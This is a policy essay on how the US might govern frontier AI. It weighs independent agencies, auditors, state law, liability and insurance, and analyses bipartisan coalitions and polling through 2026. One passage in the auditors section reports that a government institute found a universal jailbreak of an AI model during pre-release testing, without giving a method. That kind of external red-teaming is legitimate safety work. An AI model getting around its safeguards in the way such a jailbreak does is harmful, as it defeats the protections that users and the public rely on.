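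Congress used to address that fear by creating independent commissions. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, has five members who serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three can belong to the same party. For decades, presidents could remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, without giving such a reason, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this was lawful. The decision overturned a 91-year-old precedent (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026), and Congress can no longer restrict the president's power to remove the members of such agencies (Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026).

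Congress could therefore still create the bipartisan agency that most voters say they want, but a president could fire the other party's members and leave their seats empty. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks this rules out an AI agency. Just after Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, Gadinis (2026) wrote in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that only the Federal Reserve now has real independence from the White House. He pointed out that three quite different plans all give final authority to an official whom the president can fire. Bernie Sanders wants a cabinet agency, Republican Senate leader John Thune wants an office with power to block models, and a Treasury plan would create an industry regulator that reports to a Treasury official.

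Many Americans would not trust an agency under Trump. In Tech Oversight's *National Tracking Poll #2512120* (2026), conducted in December 2025, 39 percent did not trust his administration at all to regulate AI in a way that protects the public, and another 16 percent did not trust it much. Asked who benefits most when the president makes AI policy, 49 percent said "Big Tech" and 7 percent said ordinary consumers and families. Tech Oversight campaigns against the large technology companies, and offering "Big Tech" as an answer encourages suspicion of them.

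Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, reversing the earlier pattern. An agency that one president controls completely may never keep both parties' confidence for long.

The British public is similarly enthusiastic about a regulator, and Britain has a milder version of the same problem. TechRound reported that in a poll by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, 89 percent supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. But in January 2025 ministers pushed out the chair of the competition regulator because they wanted it to do more for economic growth, and temporarily replaced him with a former head of Amazon's British business.

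### Independent auditors

An auditor examines a company's models and safety procedures, compares them with a written standard and reports the result. Auditing appeals to people who distrust both politicians and AI companies, but they will want to know who pays the auditor.

Outsiders already test some models before release. Britain's AI Security Institute received early access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found a universal jailbreak (a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any subject), and published the result. Gadinis cites this as evidence that outside checks can work, but the testers depended on OpenAI for access.

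American states have begun to formalise the arrangement. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 requiring major frontier developers to have an annual independent audit. In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813, which Fathom sponsored, lets the state designate "independent verification organisations" to assess AI models. It is voluntary for AI companies, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote it. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from doing audits needed to comply with state law.

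Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association, opposed them for creating a separate Californian system. The BSA also complained that SB 813 set few minimum qualifications for verifiers and left open important questions about conflicts of interest. The association would rather have fewer rules, but a populist could make the same criticism. The bill's 2025 version was much worse on this last point. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee shows that a body that wanted to certify AI models would have audited its own independence, including its board and funding.

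Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a Standards Authority for Frontier AI without the government. It would set standards for testing models and reporting accidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies hope to launch it by early 2027. They first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

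Their model is FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms and gets most of its money from the industry. But FINRA answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which must approve its rules and can overturn its punishments. An AI version without such a supervisor would lack the main protection against companies running the regulator for their own benefit.

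Competitors have already objected. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, who accused the leading laboratories of forming a "cartel". He agreed that AI needs guardrails but asked who would write them and whose interests they would protect. Gold's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026) says Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the standards body. Both men run companies that might have to follow standards written by their rivals, but they might also prefer weaker standards.

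David Strom attacks the plan for an outside regulator that AI companies pay for, and voters who trust outside experts could reject it too. The most popular option in Navigator's poll, chosen by 48 percent, was experts outside both the industry and the government. The planned regulator would not fit that description if the companies chose its leaders and funded it. Strom and these voters would disagree about a regulator that was independent, since he wants liability instead.

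### Paying auditors without letting companies control them

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed the standards body in July, expects industry to provide most of the funding because the body will need highly paid specialists and a lot of computing power. If taxpayers paid instead, Congress or the president could cut the budget of an auditor they disliked. Industry money is less dangerous if no company can withhold it or choose who receives it.

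A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much an auditor's incentives can matter. Factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors regularly reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were higher. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent a second team to recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. Danger in an AI model is much harder to measure than pollution, but an AI auditor who fears losing a client has the same reason to be lenient.

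Accountants dealt with the related problem of who writes the standards. Gadinis describes how professional bodies set up an international committee in London in 1973, which remained "a club" for about 25 years. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules unless the committee changed. In 2001 the standard-setters became full-time, left their firms and began drawing salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto over appointments, but not over the standards themselves. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards.

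Gadinis wants something similar for AI, since a register of auditors is of little use without a standard to audit against. Together with the Gujarat experiment, his example suggests several rules for an AI auditing body:

- The law sets each developer's contribution by a formula, such as a share of its spending on AI, so a company cannot pay less after a bad report.
- The body assigns auditors by lottery and pays them from a common fund.
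- Governors of both parties nominate its board for fixed terms, and AI companies have no vote.
- Board members and auditors may not own shares in AI companies, or work for one for several years afterwards.
- A second team repeats some of the tests, and the body publishes any differences.

A compulsory levy would also reduce the need for donations from wealthy investors in AI companies, the kind of funding that made Erick Erickson and Strom suspicious of METR. The ban on later employment addresses Karpf's prediction that an evaluator would eventually apply for a job at Anthropic.

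Such an expert body would still have little power of its own. American courts generally allow private organisations to help enforce the law only under a government agency's supervision, so it would take an official or a judge to stop a dangerous model. People who see experts as part of the elite may also distrust the body however it is funded. It could do more to reassure them by publishing its methods and results so that hostile researchers could look for mistakes.

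### State law

Under state enforcement, a legislature writes the rules and the state's attorney general sues companies that break them. Voters elect the attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois, and the president cannot fire them. This protects the rules from a White House that favours AI companies, and no single official controls enforcement. Libertarians who want power divided have a reason to like it, as do populists who trust their state more than Washington.

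But all three of these states have Democratic governors, so a Republican elsewhere may feel that California is regulating the whole country. Companies also have to learn several sets of rules. Republican states have tried to write their own, but the White House opposed a transparency bill in Utah. The bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, complained about "an unelected federal bureaucrat" who was discouraging states from acting.

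Poll results on state authority vary widely with the wording of the question. Demand Progress asked about it in three ways in November 2025, and Politico asked in its May 2026 *Poll* who should set AI rules.

| Question | Republicans: federal only | Republicans: states | Democrats: federal only | Democrats: states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should states be allowed to make their own AI laws? | 41% | 47% | 30% | 57% |
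| Should there be a single national standard, or a federal minimum that states can add to? | 46% | 38% | 24% | 61% |
| If Congress passed a federal standard, should states still be able to add rules? | 40% | 44% | 22% | 64% |
| Who should set the rules, the federal government or the states? (Politico; Trump and Harris voters) | 59% | 24% | 51% | 27% |

Republicans narrowly favoured state authority when asked whether to allow it, but narrowly preferred a single national standard to a federal minimum. On the third question they leaned towards the states again, even though it opened with an argument for blocking state rules. Sampling error could account for most of these gaps, and about a third fewer people answered the last two Demand Progress questions than the first. Republicans appear closely divided, and many seem to have no firm opinion.

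Party cues may also have affected the answers. Just before asking about a single national standard, the pollsters told respondents that Republicans wanted to block state AI rules and Democrats opposed doing so. That could have pushed Republicans towards the national standard and Democrats away from it.

The Politico result measures something different from the others, which is why it seems to contradict them, especially among Democrats. People who had to choose one level of government mostly chose the federal one. Respondents to the Demand Progress questions could choose federal and state rules together, and most Democrats did. Someone can want the federal government to lead and still object to a law that stops their state from doing more. Politico's figure of 59 percent is therefore poor evidence that Trump voters want to override state laws. It does count against the idea that they want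 to leave AI to the states. Only 13 percent of them wanted the federal government to stay out and let the market decide.

The US Clean Air Act shows that a federal minimum can work. States must meet national limits on pollution but can set stricter ones for their factories. A minimum prevents states from using very weak rules to attract companies, though it does not give companies the single set of rules they want.

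### Courts and insurers

Under a liability system, developers don't need permission to release a model. Anyone the model harms can sue, and in an ordinary negligence case must show that the developer was careless and that this caused the harm. The threat of damages gives developers a reason to be careful.

Enforcing the rules through liability lawsuits avoids what libertarians fear, an official who can block a product in advance. It can also appeal to populists, because American juries are made up of ordinary people rather than officials whom the company might later hire. But a company can afford years of litigation and can settle before a jury decides. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several of the lawsuits that teenagers' families had brought against them, so no jury ruled on those cases.

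Proving what caused the harm will often be difficult. If a criminal uses an AI model to write malicious software, the company can blame the criminal and say that another model would have helped just as much. Courts also act after the damage is done, and Ball's objection still applies, because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth.

Compulsory insurance could partly solve that last problem. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion runs a 1 percent risk each year of causing $100 billion in damage. Halving that risk would save the public an average of $500 million a year, but it would save the company only $50 million, because the company can lose at most $10 billion. If the law required the company to carry $50 billion of insurance, the insurer would expect to pay out $500 million a year and would charge at least that much. Halving the risk could then cut the premium by about $250 million,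 which would pay for a lot of safety work. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the company, since it would lose money if it overlooked a danger.

This depends on the insurer knowing the risk, and nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes to calculate it from. Insurers have been cautious about much smaller dangers. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims about generative AI from general liability policies. If no insurer offered $50 billion of cover, a law requiring it would amount to a ban.

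American nuclear law offers a compromise. Since 1957 it has required reactor owners to buy private insurance, and later changes made all of them share the cost of a very large accident, up to about $16 billion in total. Congress would have to decide what to do about any damage beyond that. The cap protects the industry from ruin, so copying it for AI might look like a favour to large companies. Nuclear plants also need a federal licence, so this example does not show that insurance can replace a regulator.

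Audits and lawsuits can also conflict. According to a California Legislature analysis, the 2025 version of SB 813 would have shielded developers from liability for injuries caused by models that a private body had certified. With certifiers vouching for their own independence, companies could have bought protection from lawsuits. A safer rule would let a jury consider a good audit as evidence of care without making it a complete defence.

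### Dangers that cross borders

States cannot contain a danger that crosses their borders. If a company in a state with weak rules releases a model that helps someone make a virus, people in the state with the strictest rules can still die. When he signed the auditor laws, Newsom himself said that the scale of the technology required strong national regulation.

State rules reach further than they seem to. Several leading AI companies have their headquarters in California, and none wants to lose its customers there. A safety plan published for California is also available to everyone else. Limited reach is therefore a much weaker objection to state disclosure rules, audits and lawsuits than to state emergency powers. If a model is attacking computers across the country, fifty attorneys general cannot each go to court to stop it. Congress could give emergency powers to a federal official,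 subject to quick review by a judge, and leave the rest to the states.

The same problem arises between countries, since no American agency can inspect a Chinese laboratory. In September 2026, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI, Stan reported. Only 21 percent of Navigator's respondents picked an international organisation when asked which bodies they trusted most. But in an earlier University of Maryland survey, described by Lewitus and Thomas, voters favoured an international agency to regulate large AI projects. The gap is like the one between Navigator and Harris, because the Maryland researchers asked people to judge a proposal instead. Navigator also mentioned the United Nations, which many conservatives dislike.

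An international agency could oversee AI without the power to give countries orders. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons and report what they find, but they cannot close a reactor or punish anyone. Governments decide how to respond. An AI agency with similar limits would address part of Peter Thiel's fear of a world state, but it would also be easier to defy. North Korea expelled the nuclear inspectors in 2002 and tested its first bomb four years later.

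## When left and right have acted together, and what divides them

Since 2025, Americans on the left and right have worked together on AI several times. These alliances are a harder test of agreement than a poll, because politicians and activists risk their reputations by working with the other side. Their biggest success was defeating a clause in a bill, and they have found it much harder to pass rules of their own.

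### The 99–1 vote on state laws

In May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz suggested stopping states from regulating AI, and House Republicans put a ten-year ban in President Trump's large tax and spending bill. The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214. According to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, opposition grew only after that vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a far-right Republican from Georgia who had voted for the bill, wrote of the ban that she "would have voted NO if I had known this was in there". A no vote from her would have defeated the whole bill.

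Senate Republicans tied the ban to federal broadband subsidies, which states would lose if they kept regulating AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents, along with the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress. Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon and union leaders also opposed the ban.

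The ban's opponents had different reasons. The Republican governors objected to losing their states' powers. Megan Garcia, who had sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide, called the ban a licence to sell dangerous products. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, wanted her state to keep regulating lightly but feared the ban would undo a new law protecting children. The Texas legislature would not meet again for two years, so it could not quickly repair the damage.

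The result was less certain than the final vote suggests. Republicans held 53 of the 100 Senate seats, and three of them, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson, had rebelled. If those three had joined all 47 Democrats, the vote would have been a tie, which leaves a bill unchanged. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee could therefore decide the outcome, and she had agreed with Cruz on a five-year ban with exceptions for laws protecting children and musicians. After Bannon and others complained to her office, she abandoned the deal and wrote an amendment with the Democrat Maria Cantwell to remove the ban.

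The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1, after four in the morning on 1 July. Even Cruz voted for it, and the only vote against came from Thom Tillis, a Republican who opposed the wider bill. Cruz said his compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Many of the 99 senators probably backed the amendment only once it was clear that it would pass.

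The amendment also let Republicans defend their states without opposing Trump's main bill. Greene voted for the bill again when it came back to the House without the ban.

### From a statement to an executive order

Even more unlikely allies signed the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until it had scientific and public support. They included Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, along with Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

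The statement did not lead directly to a law, and its one sentence did not say who would enforce the prohibition. When Sanders and Greg Casar proposed a ban 11 months later, they had to decide how to enforce it, and they chose a cabinet agency and prison terms. Someone could easily sign the statement and reject their bill.

Meanwhile, Republican leaders tried to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill. They failed again, but in December Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to sue states and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws the department considered too burdensome. The order revived part of the plan that the Senate had rejected, and because it did not need a vote in Congress, opponents could not vote it down.

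The order did not stop states from passing new laws, as Illinois and California did in 2026. It also had little obvious public support. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative group, surveyed voters three times between June and November 2025 and found overwhelming opposition to preemption in both parties. Demand Progress, a group on the left, found Republicans much more evenly divided that November, so the size of Republican opposition probably depends on how the question is worded.

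In March 2026 another alliance published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for humans to stay in charge of AI. Its supporters include the Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the American Federation of Teachers and Progressive Democrats of America. These groups disagree on many issues, including schools and the family, but they can all say that people matter more than machines. The declaration let them take a shared position without committing to a particular bill. More than 50 organisations have since joined the similarly named Pro-Human AI Coalition, which works on policy and campaign messages. One of its co-founders also co-founded the Future of Life Institute.

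### The letter from Trump's allies

In a letter on 18 May 2026, Bannon and other Trump allies called for mandatory testing and government approval of powerful AI models before release. The signatories were all on the right, but many Democrats wanted the same measures. Axios' *Scoop* reported that the signatories compared AI to nuclear systems and aviation and complained about "unelected elites" experimenting on the public.

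Three days later, Trump postponed a much weaker order, which would have let companies voluntarily give security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. According to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI supported the order, but David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied against it. Sacks reportedly feared that the voluntary system would work like licensing and that a later president could make it compulsory.

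On 2 June Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary review after all. Lawyers at HSF Kramer (2026) called it "not-so 'voluntary'", because the government could threaten uncooperative companies with export controls. The letter may have helped, but officials had been negotiating over the order for weeks before it appeared. The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had given them a more urgent reason to act.

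The signatories had asked for a mandatory system but got an informal one that depended heavily on the president, which worried some supporters of regulation. When the administration used export controls to block an Anthropic model, Americans for Responsible Innovation agreed that government should be able to block models in extraordinary situations, but wanted such decisions protected from "impulse and political favoritism".

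### Humans First

The group behind the letter was Humans First. Its chair, Amy Kremer, was an early organiser of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009. She also helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Her loyalty to Trump is hard to question, but her group began at the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaign organisation that had warned of human extinction from AI.

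Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* traces the idea to talks in 2025 between the centre's leaders and Joe Allen, the writer who works with Bannon. Two of the centre's staff registered the group in January 2026, and the centre lent it money. They also asked other safety advocates who could lead its conservative half, and a former Tea Party organiser suggested Kremer.

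Humans First began as an alliance with separate left and right wings. Allen represented the right at a meeting in a New York church hall in March. One of the organisers was Jeremy Ornstein, who had become known through the Sunrise Movement, a left-wing climate group. A month later, Humans First became a purely conservative organisation led by Kremer. The left wing began to form its own group, and Allen, who had wanted to avoid party politics, quit.

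Kremer told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that the two sides use different language and work in different ways. She also thought she would lose her own supporters' trust if she had official ties to progressives. Criticism from the right also seems to have contributed to the split, because some of the critics were close to Trump.

Those critics call Humans First "astroturf", meaning a campaign that wealthy backers have disguised as a grassroots movement. Jordan Schachtel, in Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, called it a "censorship vehicle" built by effective altruists, whose movement tries to do as much good as possible and funds much AI safety work. In *Fake MAGA?*, published in the conservative Daily Wire, Berrien accused Humans First of organising its protests through a left-wing network.

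The critics are right about where the group came from. A foundation financed mainly by the Anthropic investor Dustin Moskovitz gave the Center for AI Safety more than $10.5 million between late 2022 and early 2024. Kremer said Humans First had taken no money from Moskovitz and that he had not funded the centre for several years. But months after the split, her group had not repaid the centre's loan, and she would not say how large it was. Transformer, which reported this, gets most of its money from the same foundation, so it had no obvious reason to make the connection look worse.

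Supporters of Humans First can still be genuine. At a protest against a data centre in Kenilworth, New Jersey, more than 30 people marched through heavy rain and wildfire smoke. They included Democrats, Republicans and people who disliked both parties, and those who spoke to Transformer knew little about Humans First beyond its name. Local residents had started the campaign, and Humans First joined later.

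In UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), Republicans opposed a data centre in their own community by 52 percent to 18 percent. People mentioned natural resources, disruption and electricity bills as well as distrust of AI. The poll is good evidence of grassroots opposition to data centres, but weak evidence of grassroots demand for government approval of frontier models, because a resident who succeeds in blocking a local data centre may have no further interest in AI policy.

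The Tea Party faced the same accusation in 2009, when Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic Speaker of the House, called it astroturf. Wealthy conservatives did pay for some of the groups that promoted it, but it also had many real supporters, who helped elect dozens of members of Congress the next year. Humans First has not yet shown that it can do anything similar. It could answer part of the criticism immediately by publishing the names of its donors and the size of its loan.

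Safety advocates are also openly spending money to persuade conservatives. In July 2026, Public First Action, which Anthropic had helped to fund, announced a $15 million project to increase Republican support for AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). The project may reach people who would ignore a progressive campaign, but it gives Sacks and his allies more reason to say that Anthropic is buying its own regulation.

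### Stopping something and building something

People can defeat a proposal together without agreeing on what should replace it. Paxton wanted light regulation in Texas and Sanders wanted strict regulation everywhere, but both wanted the ban on state laws removed. To pass a licensing law, they would have to agree on which models it covered, who could refuse a licence and whether states could add their own rules.

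Religious conservatives disagree about how much AI development to stop. Allen considers it blasphemous to try to build something greater than the human mind. But a group of Christian ministers wrote to the White House in May 2025 that they wanted the AI revolution to accelerate "responsibly", not slow down. Both could support protecting children from chatbots, but they would disagree about a pause.

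Humans First's later work shows how a full programme can narrow an alliance. *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026) describes the group's "America First AI Policy" platform, which would fit well with Trump's politics. Many progressives could accept limits on selling AI technology abroad, but far fewer would accept tighter immigration rules as part of an AI safety campaign.

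Left and right have acted together when the harm was easy to recognise. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and required websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and Melania Trump supported it. Conservatives accepted enforcement by a federal agency in this case, even though some digital rights groups warned that people could abuse the law to get lawful posts taken down.

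It is harder for left and right to act together on frontier AI, because legislators have to act before most voters have seen the harm. By early December 2026, several safety bills had sponsors from both parties, but none had become law. The sponsors had gone further than the people who signed statements by agreeing on who would test a model and who could stop it.

### When a poll names the parties

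The November 2025 survey by Demand Progress suggests how support for AI rules could change once voters see them as a partisan fight. It first asked about state AI laws without mentioning either party, and later told respondents that Republicans wanted to block such laws through the defence bill and that Democrats opposed blocking them.

| View | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| States should be allowed to make their own AI laws (no party named) | 47% | 57% | 10 points |
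| The defence bill should not block state AI laws (both parties named) | 32% | 65% | 33 points |
| Democrats should refuse to support a defence bill that blocks them (both parties named) | 18% | 71% | 53 points |

If the dispute delayed the defence bill, 79 percent of Democrats would blame Republicans and 64 percent of Republicans would blame Democrats. But party names cannot explain all of the widening gap, because the later questions also involved military funding. A Republican could support state AI laws and still not want them to hold up the defence bill. About 650 of the original 2,257 respondents did not answer the last question in the table.

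Another question, put only to Democrats, did not mention the defence bill. After reading that Trump and some Republicans were behind the proposal to block state laws, about 70 percent wanted their leaders to oppose it. That is 13 points more than the share who had said states should be allowed to make such laws. Trump's name may have hardened their opposition, though asking what leaders should do is not quite the same as asking about the policy.

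Voters' opinions of some AI companies have also begun to split by party. In 2024, OpenAI's reputation score was only 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, but by May 2026 the gap was 12 points, according to Axios (2026). Anthropic's gap was still 1 point, despite its dispute with the Trump administration. This counts against the idea that Republican voters already see Anthropic as a Democratic company, although the poll came before Anthropic called for a slowdown.

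Politicians can make more use of beliefs about jobs. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians. People who expected AI to replace workers tended to want policies that would delay or stop job losses, while optimists preferred help such as retraining. These views already partly followed party lines. Bannon and Casar both worry about jobs, so they could form an alliance on this issue, but they would be opposing the optimists in their own parties.

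### China

Fear of China divides people who agree that AI is dangerous. In a September 2026 Politico poll, 63 percent said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and possibly fall behind other countries (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Trump's voters were especially likely to care about keeping the lead.

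Nine months earlier, a Fox News poll had found much less division. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that 8 in 10 voters wanted careful development and only 2 in 10 wanted rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Opinion may have changed, but the questions also differed. Fox let people choose caution without saying that the United States might lose its lead, while Politico explicitly stated that risk.

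An alliance for a slowdown therefore has to decide what to do about China. Hawley wants to restrict technology exports, and Humans First included export controls in its platform. Another option is an agreement that would make China slow down too, but many conservatives would see that as a surrender of American independence. People can oppose a ban on state laws or a local data centre, however, without first deciding what to do about China.

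### Which party voters trust

Neither party had a secure lead on AI before the midterms. In July 2026, 51 percent of Americans told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. Three polls in September then asked voters to compare the parties on AI:

- A New York Times/Siena poll published on 15 September put Republicans ahead by 42 percent to 40 percent, as Rothschild (2026) reported in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*. The difference was within the margin of error.
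- Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, based on interviews between 16 and 20 September, gave Democrats a significant advantage.
- Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), published on 29 September, put Democrats ahead by 42 percent to 29 percent.

Quinnipiac's sample does not seem to have been more Democratic overall. Democrats led on the economy by 6 points in its poll and by 7 in the Times/Siena poll, and they did slightly worse on immigration in Quinnipiac's. So the difference on AI may be real. Most of the Times/Siena interviews probably took place before Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown on 12 September, and Trump spent the following days attacking AI "doomers". Voters who wanted caution may have moved towards the Democrats. But the pollsters may have worded their questions differently, and three polls are too few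 to be sure.

A Democratic lead could help safety bills pass a Democratic Congress while making them less attractive to Republicans. Trump's position was hard to follow, since he signed a safety accord with six AI companies about two weeks after those attacks. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, 77 percent of Republicans approved of Trump's overall performance but only 40 percent approved of his AI policy. Another 42 percent were unsure about his AI policy, so many of his supporters could still follow him in either direction.

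### Republican opinion after the slowdown call

No poll appears to have asked the same Republicans the same question before and after the call for a slowdown, but two pairs of surveys come close. YouGov asked in July whether AI was advancing too quickly, and the Associated Press and NORC asked a similar question in September. Fox News asked in May whether protecting the public should come before innovation, and *Trump and AI* asked people in September whether they prioritised safety or innovation.

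| View | Republicans, May or July | Republicans, September | Democrats, May or July | Democrats, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly | 56% | 54% | 68% | 76% |
| Safety should come before innovation | 77% | 73% | 83% | 80% |

The Republican figures fell by 2 and 4 points, which could easily be due to chance or the different wording. There is no sign that Republicans turned sharply against AI safety when Amodei and other company heads took it up. Among all voters, Rasmussen found that 64 percent wanted government regulation in September, up from 61 percent in March.

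Liberals and conservatives have come to differ more about the danger itself, mainly because liberals have grown more worried. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives now are. As recently as June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) found Republicans and Democrats equally likely to be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

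Shortly after the slowdown call, 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans described the risks of AI as very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Yet 73 percent of Republicans in *Trump and AI* put safety ahead of innovation. Many Republicans evidently want AI to be safe without thinking its dangers are extreme. They may support testing to protect children or prevent cyberattacks, but a bill justified mainly by the risk of extinction would appeal to far fewer of them.
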